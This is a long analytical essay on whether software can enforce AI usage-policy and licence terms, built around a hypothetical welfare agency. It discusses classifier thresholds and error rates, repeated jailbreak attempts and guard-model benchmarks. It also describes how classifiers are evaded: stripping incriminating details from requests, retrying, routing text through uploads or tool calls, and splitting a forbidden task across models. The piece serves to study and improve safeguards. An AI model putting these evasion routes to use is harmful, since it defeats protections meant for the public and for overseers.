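A third class of terms depends on facts about the user, such as a profession, an age or an employer. Anyone can type "I am a doctor", so the software needs a credential, meaning a signed statement from somebody in a position to know, such as a medical register. The statement is only as reliable as its issuer. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has a restriction of this kind for companies with a place of business in the European Union. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that incorporates the models, so checking it would require establishing both where a company is based and whether it is building a product or using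 somebody else's.

Terms about purpose and later use depend on a person's intentions or on events after the model answers. Klyman quotes a rule from AI21 Labs against automatically posting the model's text to a public site where more than 100 people may view it. When the model writes the text, the software has no information about where it will be posted or how many people will read it.

Finally, some terms use a legal or evaluative standard, with words such as "lawful", "appropriate" or "meaningful". Unlike disputes over terms about purpose, disputes over these may not be settled by more information. Two honest experts could watch a film of a caseworker reading a file for ten minutes and still disagree about whether the review was meaningful. A language model can offer an opinion, possibly quite a good one, on whether a request is lawful. But a court or regulator decides, perhaps years later,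 and "lawful" in a licence refers to that decision.

Many terms, including most of the agency's, combine conditions from more than one class. The least visible condition in such a term limits what software can establish about it.

| The agency's term | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the named model version and tools | Deployment | The measurement can cover the model's hash, the list of tools and their code |
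| 2. No help with biological weapons | Content, partly purpose | Instructions for making a pathogen more contagious are recognisable; a question about ordinary laboratory equipment is not |
| 3. No fraudulent messages | Content, partly purpose | Some requests reveal the deceit and others look like everyday letters |
| 4. Only licensed clinicians ask prescribing questions | Content and user | Software must recognise the question, then check a credential for the person asking |
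| 5. No tracking of individuals without a legal basis | Content and legal standard | Software may recognise tracking, but a lawyer may have to say whether a warrant or statute covers it |
| 6. A person reviews every benefits decision | Later use, with an evaluative standard | The review comes after the answer, and people can disagree about what counts as a review |

The fourth term requires software to judge content as well as check credentials, and judging content is also difficult. Suppose a receptionist asks, "How many 5 mg tablets make 0.2 mg per kilogram for someone who weighs 50 kilograms?" The answer is two tablets. A classifier may well label this as arithmetic, in which case the credential check never runs.

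Software could check part of the fifth term. If a warrant covers a claimant's bank records from January to March, and an investigator asks about telephone locations in April, software with a signed, structured copy of the warrant could refuse the request. It would be less reliable at judging whether a warrant for the claimant's "associates" covers a cousin who once lent the claimant a car. So the agency could honestly claim that its software rejects requests outside a warrant's dates and record types, but not that every request the software allows has a legal basis.

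### The phishing email and the ordinary one

Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money, usually by imitating an organisation they trust. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) ask how anyone could stop a model from writing a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one, an example they take from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They conclude that in many cases a reasonable technical safeguard is "simply impossible".

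A welfare agency provides a simple example of the problem. Suppose an employee asks the model for a short, polite message telling claimants that their payment is on hold until they confirm their bank details through the link below. The agency presumably sends messages like this every week. An employee who wanted to steal from claimants could ask for the same message in the same words, then paste in a link to a fake website and send it from a private account. The prompt, the output and the user's role are the same in both cases. The link and the sending account differ, but the model server receives neither.

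Other requests for help with fraud are easy to recognise, such as asking the model to pose as the tax office and frighten pensioners into revealing their passwords, or to write a message that will get past a bank's fraud checks. The agency's third term is therefore a content term when a request reveals the deceit, and a classifier can enforce it, with some errors. It is a term about purpose when the request looks innocent.

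The split matters when somebody reports a test result. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent requests in a test set. People generally build such sets from examples that a reader can recognise as fraudulent, because otherwise nobody could label them. The 95 per cent therefore applies only to the recognisable half of the term. A careful fraudster can also evade the classifier by leaving out the incriminating details. The classifier may still be worth having, since it stops careless people and denies help to those who need the model to plan the deceit. But the agency should claim only that the classifier blocks recognisable requests for fraudulent messages, not that nobody can use its model for fraud.

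The same split affects biological weapons, though probably less severely. An innocent-looking letter can be all a fraudster needs, but someone trying to make a pathogen more contagious needs technical help, and at some point the request for it is likely to be recognisable. The share of harmful uses that can pass as ordinary requests differs between terms, so a drafter has to consider it separately for each.

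### Terms from four published policies

The agency wrote its own licence terms with its model owner, and many terms in the published policies are harder to check than those. The examples below come from Anthropic's policy (in effect from November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*), OpenAI's policy of November 20, 2026, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's policy for Llama 3. The sorting assumes an enforcement point that sees the prompt, the output and basic account data.

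| Term | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Deployment | The software can insert the notice itself, if the measured image includes the user interface |
| Anthropic: nobody may give others access in breach of its supported-regions policy | User | A network address can mislead, so the software needs a reliable record of where the user is |
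| Anthropic: no searching for flaws in a computer system without its owner's authorisation | Content and a third party's permission | The same technical work is allowed with permission, which only the system's owner can confirm |
| Anthropic: no creating several accounts to avoid detection | User and purpose | Software needs evidence that one person holds the accounts, and people may have innocent reasons for having two |
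| OpenAI: no using outputs to train a substitute for its models | Later use | Training happens afterwards, on other machines |
| OpenAI: no academic dishonesty | Purpose and an outside rule | An essay may be homework or practice, and schools differ on what help they allow |
| OpenAI: no law enforcement or intelligence uses without its approval | User and purpose | Software can check whether a customer has approval, but a customer without it may not reveal the purpose |
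| OpenAI: no tools for tailored advice that needs a licence without "appropriate involvement" by a professional | User and evaluative standard | A credential can identify the professional; somebody must judge whether the involvement was appropriate |
| Google: no sexually explicit content | Content, with evaluative exceptions | The text is visible, but Google may make exceptions for education, science or art |
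| Google: no tracking people without their consent | Content and a third party's consent | The person who must consent is not the one sending the request |
| Google: no claiming that a human alone created the output, "in order to deceive" | Later use and purpose | The user makes the claim after receiving the text |
| Meta: no malicious code | Content | The code is visible, though software may misjudge what it does |
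| Meta: no military use | Purpose | Translating a list of spare parts looks the same for an army and a bus company |
| Meta: disclose known dangers to end users "appropriately" | Evaluative standard | The duty concerns how a company informs its users, not any single request |

Later research on monitors extended Schneider's account. Basin and colleagues describe models in which a monitor can insert and suppress actions as well as halt the system. The AI notice is an example of insertion. Software that adds the notice to every conversation does not have to detect whether anybody forgot it. But if the agency's staff copy the text into a letter, they may leave the notice out.

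These policies repeatedly refer to permission and consent from third parties. As with facts about the user, software can learn about these only from someone else's statement, but they are harder to establish. An employer can issue credentials to all its staff in advance, but nobody can collect them in advance from every person a user might want to track or from the owner of every computer a user might want to test.

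Google attaches the phrase "in order to deceive" to four of its restrictions, including the one on impersonating real people. Without the phrase, the ban on impersonation would be close to a content term, since software can often recognise a letter written in a named politician's voice. Because of the phrase, the software must also judge whether the user intends to deceive people. Google had good reason to add it, because a flat ban would cover satire and historical fiction. An agency that needs neither could leave the phrase out of its own licence and get a term that is easier to check.

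### What developers forbade in 2024 and what they forbid now

Klyman's survey covers the 30 policies as they stood in April 2024. Developers restricted misinformation and harassment most often, with explicit bans in 26 policies each. Bans relating to privacy, discrimination and harm to children appeared in 21 each. Only nine policies restricted political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons and seven surveillance. Anthropic's policy covered 69 of the 127 restrictions, OpenAI's 46 and Meta's 44. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered six.

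All 30 policies forbade content that violates the law, so the restriction developers shared most widely is one that software cannot decide. Klyman reasonably defends including it on the grounds that a general reference to the law covers risks nobody thought to list and keeps up when the law changes. Keeping up with the law is a disadvantage for software, because a new statute changes the meaning of the term as soon as it takes effect, while the classifier and its measurement stay the same until somebody updates them.

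Klyman's survey counts the subjects that policies cover, but two policies on the same subject can differ greatly in how easily software can check them. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned misinformation altogether, while the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable falsehoods intended to cause harm. Checking either ban requires determining whether a statement is true, and checking the narrower one also requires determining whether its writer intended harm.

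Some of the 2024 findings still hold. Google's rule on surveillance is worded almost the same as the one Klyman quoted, and Google and Meta still have no general ban on political campaigning. Others are out of date. In 2024 only four developers explicitly banned content promoting eating disorders, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among them. Both now forbid it, so each has one more content term.

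Other changes have moved a subject from one class to another. Klyman listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI still does. Anthropic now forbids deceiving voters, impersonating candidates and disrupting elections, but not campaigning itself. This change is probably fairer to ordinary campaigners, but it makes the policy harder for software to check. A classifier can recognise a campaign leaflet fairly well but has much more difficulty detecting whether the leaflet misstates an opponent's voting record.

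OpenAI's rules on military work, by contrast, have become easier for software to check. Klyman reports that in January 2024 the company deleted a line forbidding "military and warfare" uses. It now requires its own review and approval for national security purposes. If a customer declares such a purpose, software can check whether the account has an approval, which is easier than deciding whether a request for a translation is military.

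The ban on training other models has grown more detailed without becoming easier to check. In 2024, OpenAI was one of 16 developers that had no explicit ban on training with outputs but forbade customers to build competing services. Its policy now covers supplying labels, scores and rankings for use in training a substitute model, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification of existing restrictions. The policy still allows customers to use the models to evaluate other models. A customer may therefore ask which of two answers is better in order to compare products, but not in order to train a substitute. A customer who collects rankings for a comparison and later decides to train a substitute on them also breaches the policy, even though each request was permitted when the customer sent it.

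### How far context and history reveal purpose

Developers do not judge each prompt in isolation, so purpose may be more visible than the phishing example suggests. According to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for "activity and behavior that suggest misuse". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and user reports among the company's methods. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company may revoke access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan violence.

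This objection is partly right. A user's history adds information to v, and two requests that look the same alone may look different in context. Suppose the employee who wants a message about bank details has spent the afternoon asking how banks design their login pages, which claimants live alone, and how long the agency takes to notice a changed account number. A reviewer who saw these requests would have good reason to be suspicious. Some innocent-looking requests therefore become checkable with error once the enforcement point can see the user's earlier requests.

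This pattern of questions is suspicious, but it falls far short of proving that an employee intends fraud. If one in 10,000 employees who draft payment notices intends fraud, and the pattern is 200 times as common among fraudsters as among their colleagues, then about one in 50 employees who show it is a fraudster. The others might include a security trainer preparing a course on scams, or an auditor looking for weaknesses in the agency's procedures. Those odds justify having someone review the case, but they are a poor basis for blocking people automatically.

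A user can also shorten the history the software sees by asking one question at work and the next on a personal phone. A dishonest operator could make the agency's gateway attach a new identity to every request, so the software would treat a suspicious series of questions as unrelated questions from different people. A credential signed by an independent identity provider would make faking identities harder, but it would not reveal what people did on other systems.

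Keeping histories also creates privacy risks. Klyman warns that enforcing a policy may require close monitoring of users, which could breach privacy if the records are poorly protected. The agency's records would contain claimants' diagnoses and bank details. Google and OpenAI can have their own staff review suspicious activity on their services. The agency's model owner cannot, so either the agency would have to investigate its own employees or software inside the TEE would have to do the first stage of the review.

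A history also cannot include a decision the user has not made yet. An employee may draft a payment notice honestly in March, run into debt, and use the notice to steal in June. Even perfect knowledge of the employee's mind in March would not have revealed a forbidden purpose.

Anthropic's real-time cybersecurity safeguards cover some work that both attackers and legitimate researchers do, and researchers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access. The company can then rely on what it has learned about the applicant instead of trying to infer a purpose from the text of each prompt. Part of the question about purpose becomes a question about the user, which software can answer by checking a credential. The credential shows that Anthropic has approved the researcher, but only the owner of the system under test can confirm that the researcher has permission to attack it.

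## Choosing and judging a classifier's threshold

The agency's bans on help with biological weapons and on fraudulent messages rely on a classifier, which will sometimes make mistakes. Lowering its threshold catches more prohibited requests but also blocks more permitted ones, and raising it does the reverse. Attestation can establish which threshold a machine loaded, but not whether that threshold was a good choice.

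### From a score to a decision

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a classifier that scores a request and its answer from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble learned patterns of safe and harmful content. ResponseGuard rechecks the answer after each sentence and stops the model once the score reaches the threshold. Na designed the score to take intermediate values. If almost every text scored 0.01 or 0.99, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change very little.

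Published results for *SelfGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to get around a model's safeguards, illustrate the trade-off. At a threshold of 0.30, it caught every harmful input in the test, but about a quarter of the inputs it flagged were harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.40 reduced that share to about an eighth, but it then missed about 2 per cent of the harmful inputs.

A threshold means little unless the classifier is named. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should offer help, a different task in which thresholds work the same way. Keeping false alarms to 2 per cent required a threshold of 0.205 for one model and 0.725 for another. A licence that specifies only a threshold of 0.5 could therefore become much stricter or looser when the owner updates the classifier.

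Two deployments can also attest correctly with different thresholds. Suppose the model owner builds two images that differ only in their threshold and puts both measurements on the accepted list, perhaps while testing the second. The agency can start either image, and the key service will release the key. Someone who sees only that the check passed cannot tell which threshold is in use.

### Two thresholds for the agency

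In this example, 100 of the agency's million daily requests breach a content term. The owner is choosing between two score thresholds for the same classifier, A and B, and A is lower.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Prohibited requests missed each day | 5 | 40 |
| Prohibited requests blocked each day | 95 | 60 |
| Permitted requests blocked each day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
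| Share of blocks that are right | about 9% | about 38% |

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds negligible, but more than nine in ten of the blocks at threshold A are mistakes. Permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny share of them exceeds all the prohibited requests together. The share of blocks that are right, called precision, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

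where π is the share of requests that are prohibited, t is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false alarm rate. For threshold A, π is 0.0001, t is 0.95 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.087.

A can still be the better choice despite its low precision. Moving from B to A stops 35 more prohibited requests a day and blocks about 900 more permitted ones, or roughly 26 for each extra breach stopped. That is worthwhile if the breach is help with a biological weapon and a false alarm only means rephrasing a question. It may not be for a minor breach, particularly if the false alarms delay people's payments. The agency might reasonably use a different threshold for each term, but false alarms add up across classifiers. Four content classifiers, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, could together block as many as 4,000 permitted requests a day.

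Precision on a test set can be very misleading about precision in use. With the same classifier and threshold, 99.9 per cent of A's blocks would be right if half the requests in a test were prohibited. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. In test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks made up 16 to 86 per cent of the set, and no evaluation varied that share.

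They then tested their own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal session about 88 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The breach rate at the agency is 200 times lower than that 2 per cent.

Precision also depends on which permitted requests people send. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. The agency's fraud investigators ask about scams all day, so they might receive most of the false alarms. If they send 2,000 of the million requests and account for 600 of the 1,000 mistaken blocks, their false alarm rate is about 30 per cent, even though the agency-wide rate is 0.1 per cent.

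Nobody knows how many prohibited requests the agency receives. If it received 1,000 a day instead of 100, nearly half of A's blocks would be right, even though the classifier had not improved. A licence should therefore limit the miss rate and the false alarm rate, which do not change merely because breaches become more common, and treat precision as an estimate for planning staff time.

### Twenty tries by one person

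A miss rate describes a single request, but someone who is blocked can try again. If each try independently gets through with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With threshold A's miss rate of 5 per cent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At threshold B, five tries give a 92 per cent chance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1 per cent chance per try grows to about 60 per cent over 90 tries. The paper cautions that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt, or requests that differ in difficulty.

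Both cautions apply to the agency. Suppose that nine-tenths of forbidden requests are of a kind the classifier misses 1 per cent of the time, and the remaining tenth are of a kind it misses 41 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is 5 per cent. Someone with a request of the first kind has an 18 per cent chance of success in 20 tries, while someone with a request of the second kind is almost certain to succeed. Averaged over all requests, the chance is 26 per cent, not the 64 per cent that the formula gives. So the formula can overstate the risk from most requests and understate the risk from the rest.

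*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the success rate of attacks on language models varies between requests. From 100 tries per request, its method predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. One attack method did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A comparison based on single tries can therefore rank two safeguards wrongly against an attacker who keeps trying.

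People also learn from being blocked, which makes later tries more likely to succeed than the formula implies. Resending the same prompt doesn't change the result from a prompt classifier that always gives the same text the same score, but it may still produce a different answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old open model, 50 undisguised harmful requests. Their stricter judge found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once, but found at least one for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times.

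The agency can limit repeated attempts by locking an account after three blocks. With a 5 per cent miss rate and independent tries, this cuts the chance of success from 64 per cent to 14 per cent. However, it relies on each person having a single stable identity, and it would soon lock out the fraud investigators unless someone reviewed their blocks.

Some evaluations measure how well safeguards hold up against persistent attackers instead of the miss rate per request. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) counts the harmful behaviours for which attackers succeeded at least once without being flagged by the monitor. The monitor reduced that count from 77 to 16 of 88 behaviours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them reliably.

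### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic examples written from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

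Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor. The first generation judged prompts and answers separately, which allowed people to split a harmful meaning between the two. The new system reads the answer together with the prompt, and it works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes. It averages over neighbouring words, so that one odd word does not trigger it.
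2. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, a separate language model also judges the exchange. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55 per cent of the weight, and refuses if the result passes a second threshold.

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe only sends exchanges on for a closer look. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. The team measured these rates in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without controlling the replies. At the agency's volume, the same rates would mean 55,000 second looks and 500 refusals a day. Anthropic puts the additional computing at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

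Anthropic says the new design's refusal rate is 87 per cent lower than the original system's 0.38 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also ran a version of the older design with its thresholds set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and it refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the choice of threshold and other changes to the old system, rather than from the new design.

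The evidence on security comes from paid attackers who looked for one method that would work on eight weapons questions. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. This is a good result, but with only one success in the second test, the true difference could be much larger or smaller. Nobody found a method that got this much detail on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find such methods against an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

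A licence should not quote one success in 198,000 attempts as a miss rate, because many of the attempts were part of a search for a working method, and a method counted as a success only if it worked on most of the questions. The figure closest to a miss rate comes from a separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, the best probe alone let about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeed.

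These results are relevant to the agency's second term, on biological weapons, but not to fraud or tracking. A licensor who wanted this design for the agency would also have to fix more than one number. Raising the first threshold lets more exchanges skip the second stage, which can increase misses even if the second threshold stays the same. The weights that combine the scores matter too. The probe was built for one model's internal activity, so the owner would have to test it again after changing the model.

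### Rates on public test sets

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to a public chatbot. The 46 per cent miss rate means that recall, the share of unsafe examples caught, was 0.54. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were unsafe, was 0.59. Together with the 11 per cent false alarm rate, these figures imply that between a fifth and a quarter of the examples were unsafe. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, only about 7 per cent of ToxicChat's full test set is toxic. With that mix and the same error rates, precision would be about 0.27.

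Changing one setting can matter more than changing the classifier. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 classifiers on 79,331 English prompts and found that they caught between 16 and 84 per cent of unsafe content. Qwen Guard, which labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, ranked first with 84 per cent when "controversial" was counted as unsafe, but it caught only 47 per cent and would have ranked tenth when "controversial" was counted as safe.

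Harsh and colleagues consider the first setting justified because they regard missed harm as worse than a false alarm. But their figures imply that it raised the false alarm rate from about 7 per cent to 46 per cent. The agency could not run a service that blocked nearly half of permitted requests. The agency's actual rate would probably be lower, because all the safe examples in the test came from a collection of toxic and near-toxic internet text. Even so, the ranking by recall is a poor guide for the agency.

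*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for 18 classifiers, using 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6 per cent of unsafe ones and flagging 9.1 per cent of safe ones. At those rates, it would block about 91,000 of the agency's permitted requests a day to stop 90 prohibited ones. Judging answers was harder. The most balanced classifier missed 10.6 per cent of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8 per cent of safe ones. The safe and unsafe prompts in this test come from different collections, so a classifier may classify some of them correctly just by telling the collections apart.

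One classifier's results can vary greatly between tests. Llama Guard 4 missed 67 per cent of the unsafe prompts in the test by Harsh and colleagues. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Llama Guard 4 missed 46 per cent of jailbreaks collected from real use and flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts. This false alarm rate is the same as threshold A's, but the miss rate is worse than threshold B's. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two other classifiers each blocked more than 98 per cent of harmful medical queries, but one also blocked 6.4 per cent of harmless queries and the other 1.3 per cent.

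Artificial Analysis ran its comparison independently but in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers tested. It used 7,232 prompts from three public sets and concluded that "there is no single best guardrail". It advises customers to favour whichever error does them less harm and to look at recall on the harms in their own field instead of overall scores. For the agency, that means testing on welfare and clinical requests in the languages its staff use, because an overall score could hide a complete failure on tracking.

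The test's labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) judged that 77 per cent of the harmful examples its own classifier had apparently missed were harmless texts with the wrong label, but it blamed the label for only 3 per cent of the apparent false alarms. These judgements may be right, since public test sets do contain jokes and obvious exaggerations labelled as harmful. But if a vendor could make such corrections after a test, a measured miss rate of 10 per cent could become about 2.5 per cent.

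If a test judges answers instead of prompts, the choice of judge also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues measured jailbreaks that translate a request into a less common language. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96 per cent as successful, while a language model that read the answers counted 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one target model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

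### What a licence should fix besides the hash

The hash identifies the classifier and settings that the agency loaded. The licence also has to say how well they must work and what the agency must do when they flag a request. For the fraud term, using threshold A, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Possible entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The exact score for this classifier version, including any first-stage threshold and the treatment of labels such as "controversial" | The same model can behave very differently under another setting |
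| Required rates | At most 5% missed and 0.1% false alarms, with a separate limit on false alarms for fraud investigators | A classifier that blocks everything has no misses, and one that blocks nothing has no false alarms |
| Test set | A named, dated collection of the agency's kinds of request, with fixed labels and a named judge for disputes | Either side could otherwise choose an easier test or change the answers |
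| Changes | The owner proposes a new threshold, both parties approve it after a fresh test, and the owner removes the old measurement | The operator could otherwise start an older, looser image |
| Flagged requests | Block, log or warn, with a deadline for reviewing mistakes | A flag has no effect unless the software or a person acts on it |

A drafter could easily make the mistake of limiting only one of the two rates, which would let a vendor meet the limit by moving the threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes the mathematical point that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the share of unsafe content a detector misses. The test set also needs enough safe and unsafe examples to support the stated rates.

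Both parties should have to approve any change to the threshold, whether it is raised or lowered. An owner worried about its reputation might lower the threshold after a scandal and leave the agency with thousands of blocked requests. The agency might want to raise it after complaints from its staff. The owner may need to act alone in an emergency, such as when it learns of a trick that defeats the classifier, so the licence could let it lower the threshold temporarily. The change would expire unless the agency agreed to it.

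If reviewing a block takes three minutes, threshold A creates about 55 hours of work a day and threshold B about eight. The agency could use both thresholds, blocking requests at B and only logging those that score between A and B. This would block about 160 requests a day and log about 935, of which 35 would be prohibited. Those 35 would still receive answers, so logging suits terms where a later investigation can limit the harm. It would be a poor choice for a term on biological weapons, because the answer itself may cause the harm.

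For requests in the middle band, another option is for the software to warn the user which term the request may breach and ask for a reason before continuing. This takes an honest employee a few seconds and may prevent an accidental breach, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie. For blocked requests, the licence should provide a quick route to a person who can help, since one of the day's thousand false alarms may block a clinician asking about a dose at three in the morning.

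## Finding the prohibited uses a classifier does not cover

A miss rate applies only to the kinds of request used to measure it. The agency's licence forbids several kinds of content, so somebody has to check whether a classifier covers each one.

### A map from terms to classifiers

A table is enough to find these gaps. Each row is a prohibited use, described narrowly enough that a tester could write an example of it. "Fraud" is too broad, because a classifier might recognise messages that impersonate the tax office but not forged payslips. The columns record which classifier should block the use and the conditions under which it works. A cell counts as filled only if somebody has run examples through the test deployment and seen the system block them. A vendor's claim that its product detects fraud needs to be tested in the same way.

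The agency's first map might look like this, with invented details:

| Forbidden use | Classifier | Languages | Attached files | Tool calls | Long conversations | Exempted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Biology classifier | English, French | Text files only | Covered | Covered | Public health laboratory |
| Messages impersonating an official body | Fraud section of the written policy | English | None | None | Latest message only | Fraud investigators |
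| Prescribing questions from people who are not clinicians | None | None | None | None | None | Not applicable |
| Inferring a person's movements | None | None | None | None | None | Not applicable |

Two of the four rows have no classifier at all. For prescribing questions, this also means that the credential check never runs.

The gaps in the fraud row are easier to overlook. The system blocks an employee who types a scam message for the model to improve, but not one who uploads a scan of the same message. If the model can send email through a tool, it might put the fraudulent text in the email, which the classifier does not read, and reply to the user only with "Done". The agency has also exempted its fraud investigators because their work triggered most of the false alarms. Investigators can search claimants' payment records, so the exemption removes the safeguard from some of the people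 best placed to steal.

Some gaps are easy to close without a new classifier. The measured code could refuse any file type the classifier cannot read, so staff would have to paste in the text. It could also send the classifier the contents of every tool call, along with the reply.

### What laboratories publish about scope

Published information about deployed classifiers covers far fewer uses than the usage policies prohibit. The universal standards in Anthropic's current policy, which apply to every user, contain 88 prohibitions under 15 headings. The policy mentions real-time safeguards only "in select domains". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 earlier in 2026, the model's system card (the safety report published with it) named four areas with their own interventions: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts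 to train other models on Claude's answers, and the development of frontier AI models. On a rough count, these areas correspond to about one in six of the 88 prohibitions.

This comparison overstates the gap, because Anthropic also has classifiers it does not describe in detail, and it trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of those refusals in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the additional safeguards used in production. When reached directly, with no system prompt, the model avoided giving harmful help in 94.7 per cent of cases. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.5 per cent. If the agency relies on the model's refusals where it has no classifier, the system prompt should be in the measured image. The seven languages do not include Portuguese,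 so the agency would need its own tests for Portuguese-speaking claimants.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It shows how little a classifier for a neighbouring subject might do for the agency:

| Activity | Intended treatment | Relevance to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware; phishing that delivers malware | Block everything | Covers a small part of the fraud term |
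| Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users | Affects the agency's security staff |
| Identifying people or systems from public sources | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution | Unreliable for the tracking term |
| Fixing known flaws; security training | Allow | None of the terms forbids it |
| Scams without malware; general financial crime | Outside the classifiers' scope | Leaves most of the fraud term uncovered |

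Anthropic adds that other classifiers block some of the out-of-scope activities. A licensor would have to ask which activities they block, and whether the image that the agency runs includes those classifiers.

The scope also changes between versions. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1 allows requests to find flaws in source code but still blocks the same requests for compiled programs. Anthropic considers searches of compiled programs more useful to attackers.

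Coverage of biology has changed even more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier to allow more everyday health and educational questions. In testing, retraining reduced the number of blocks by about 85 per cent. A clinician at the agency would have found the launch version nearly useless for interpreting laboratory results. The licence should therefore cite a dated description of the classifier's scope, because "Anthropic's biology classifier" could mean either version.

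When these classifiers block a request, Anthropic usually passes it to a less capable model. The agency's first term permits only one model, so its software would have to refuse the request unless the licence named a second.

Someone who checks only the model can miss exemptions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and therefore the same hash, but Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of the biology and cybersecurity safeguards for vetted customers. OpenAI's Astra model, by contrast, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

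Companies that run other developers' models have not reliably filled the gaps. In 2024, Klyman found little evidence that they filtered requests to match each developer's policy, even though tools to do so were available. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer among several, including offline monitoring of traffic. At the agency, the model owner cannot see the traffic, so a gap in the classifiers matters more than it would on Anthropic's own service.

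### Forbidden tasks made of permitted requests

A classifier can classify every request correctly and still fail to prevent a forbidden task, because people can divide the task into parts that are each permitted. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) tested this by pairing a frontier model with a weaker one. The weaker model attempted the harmful task and used the frontier model only for related harmless work. The tasks included writing malicious scripts and, in a simulated setting, manipulating particular people. In a comparison of two weaker and three frontier models, both weaker models did best with a frontier model's help, and with that help they outperformed every frontier model working alone.

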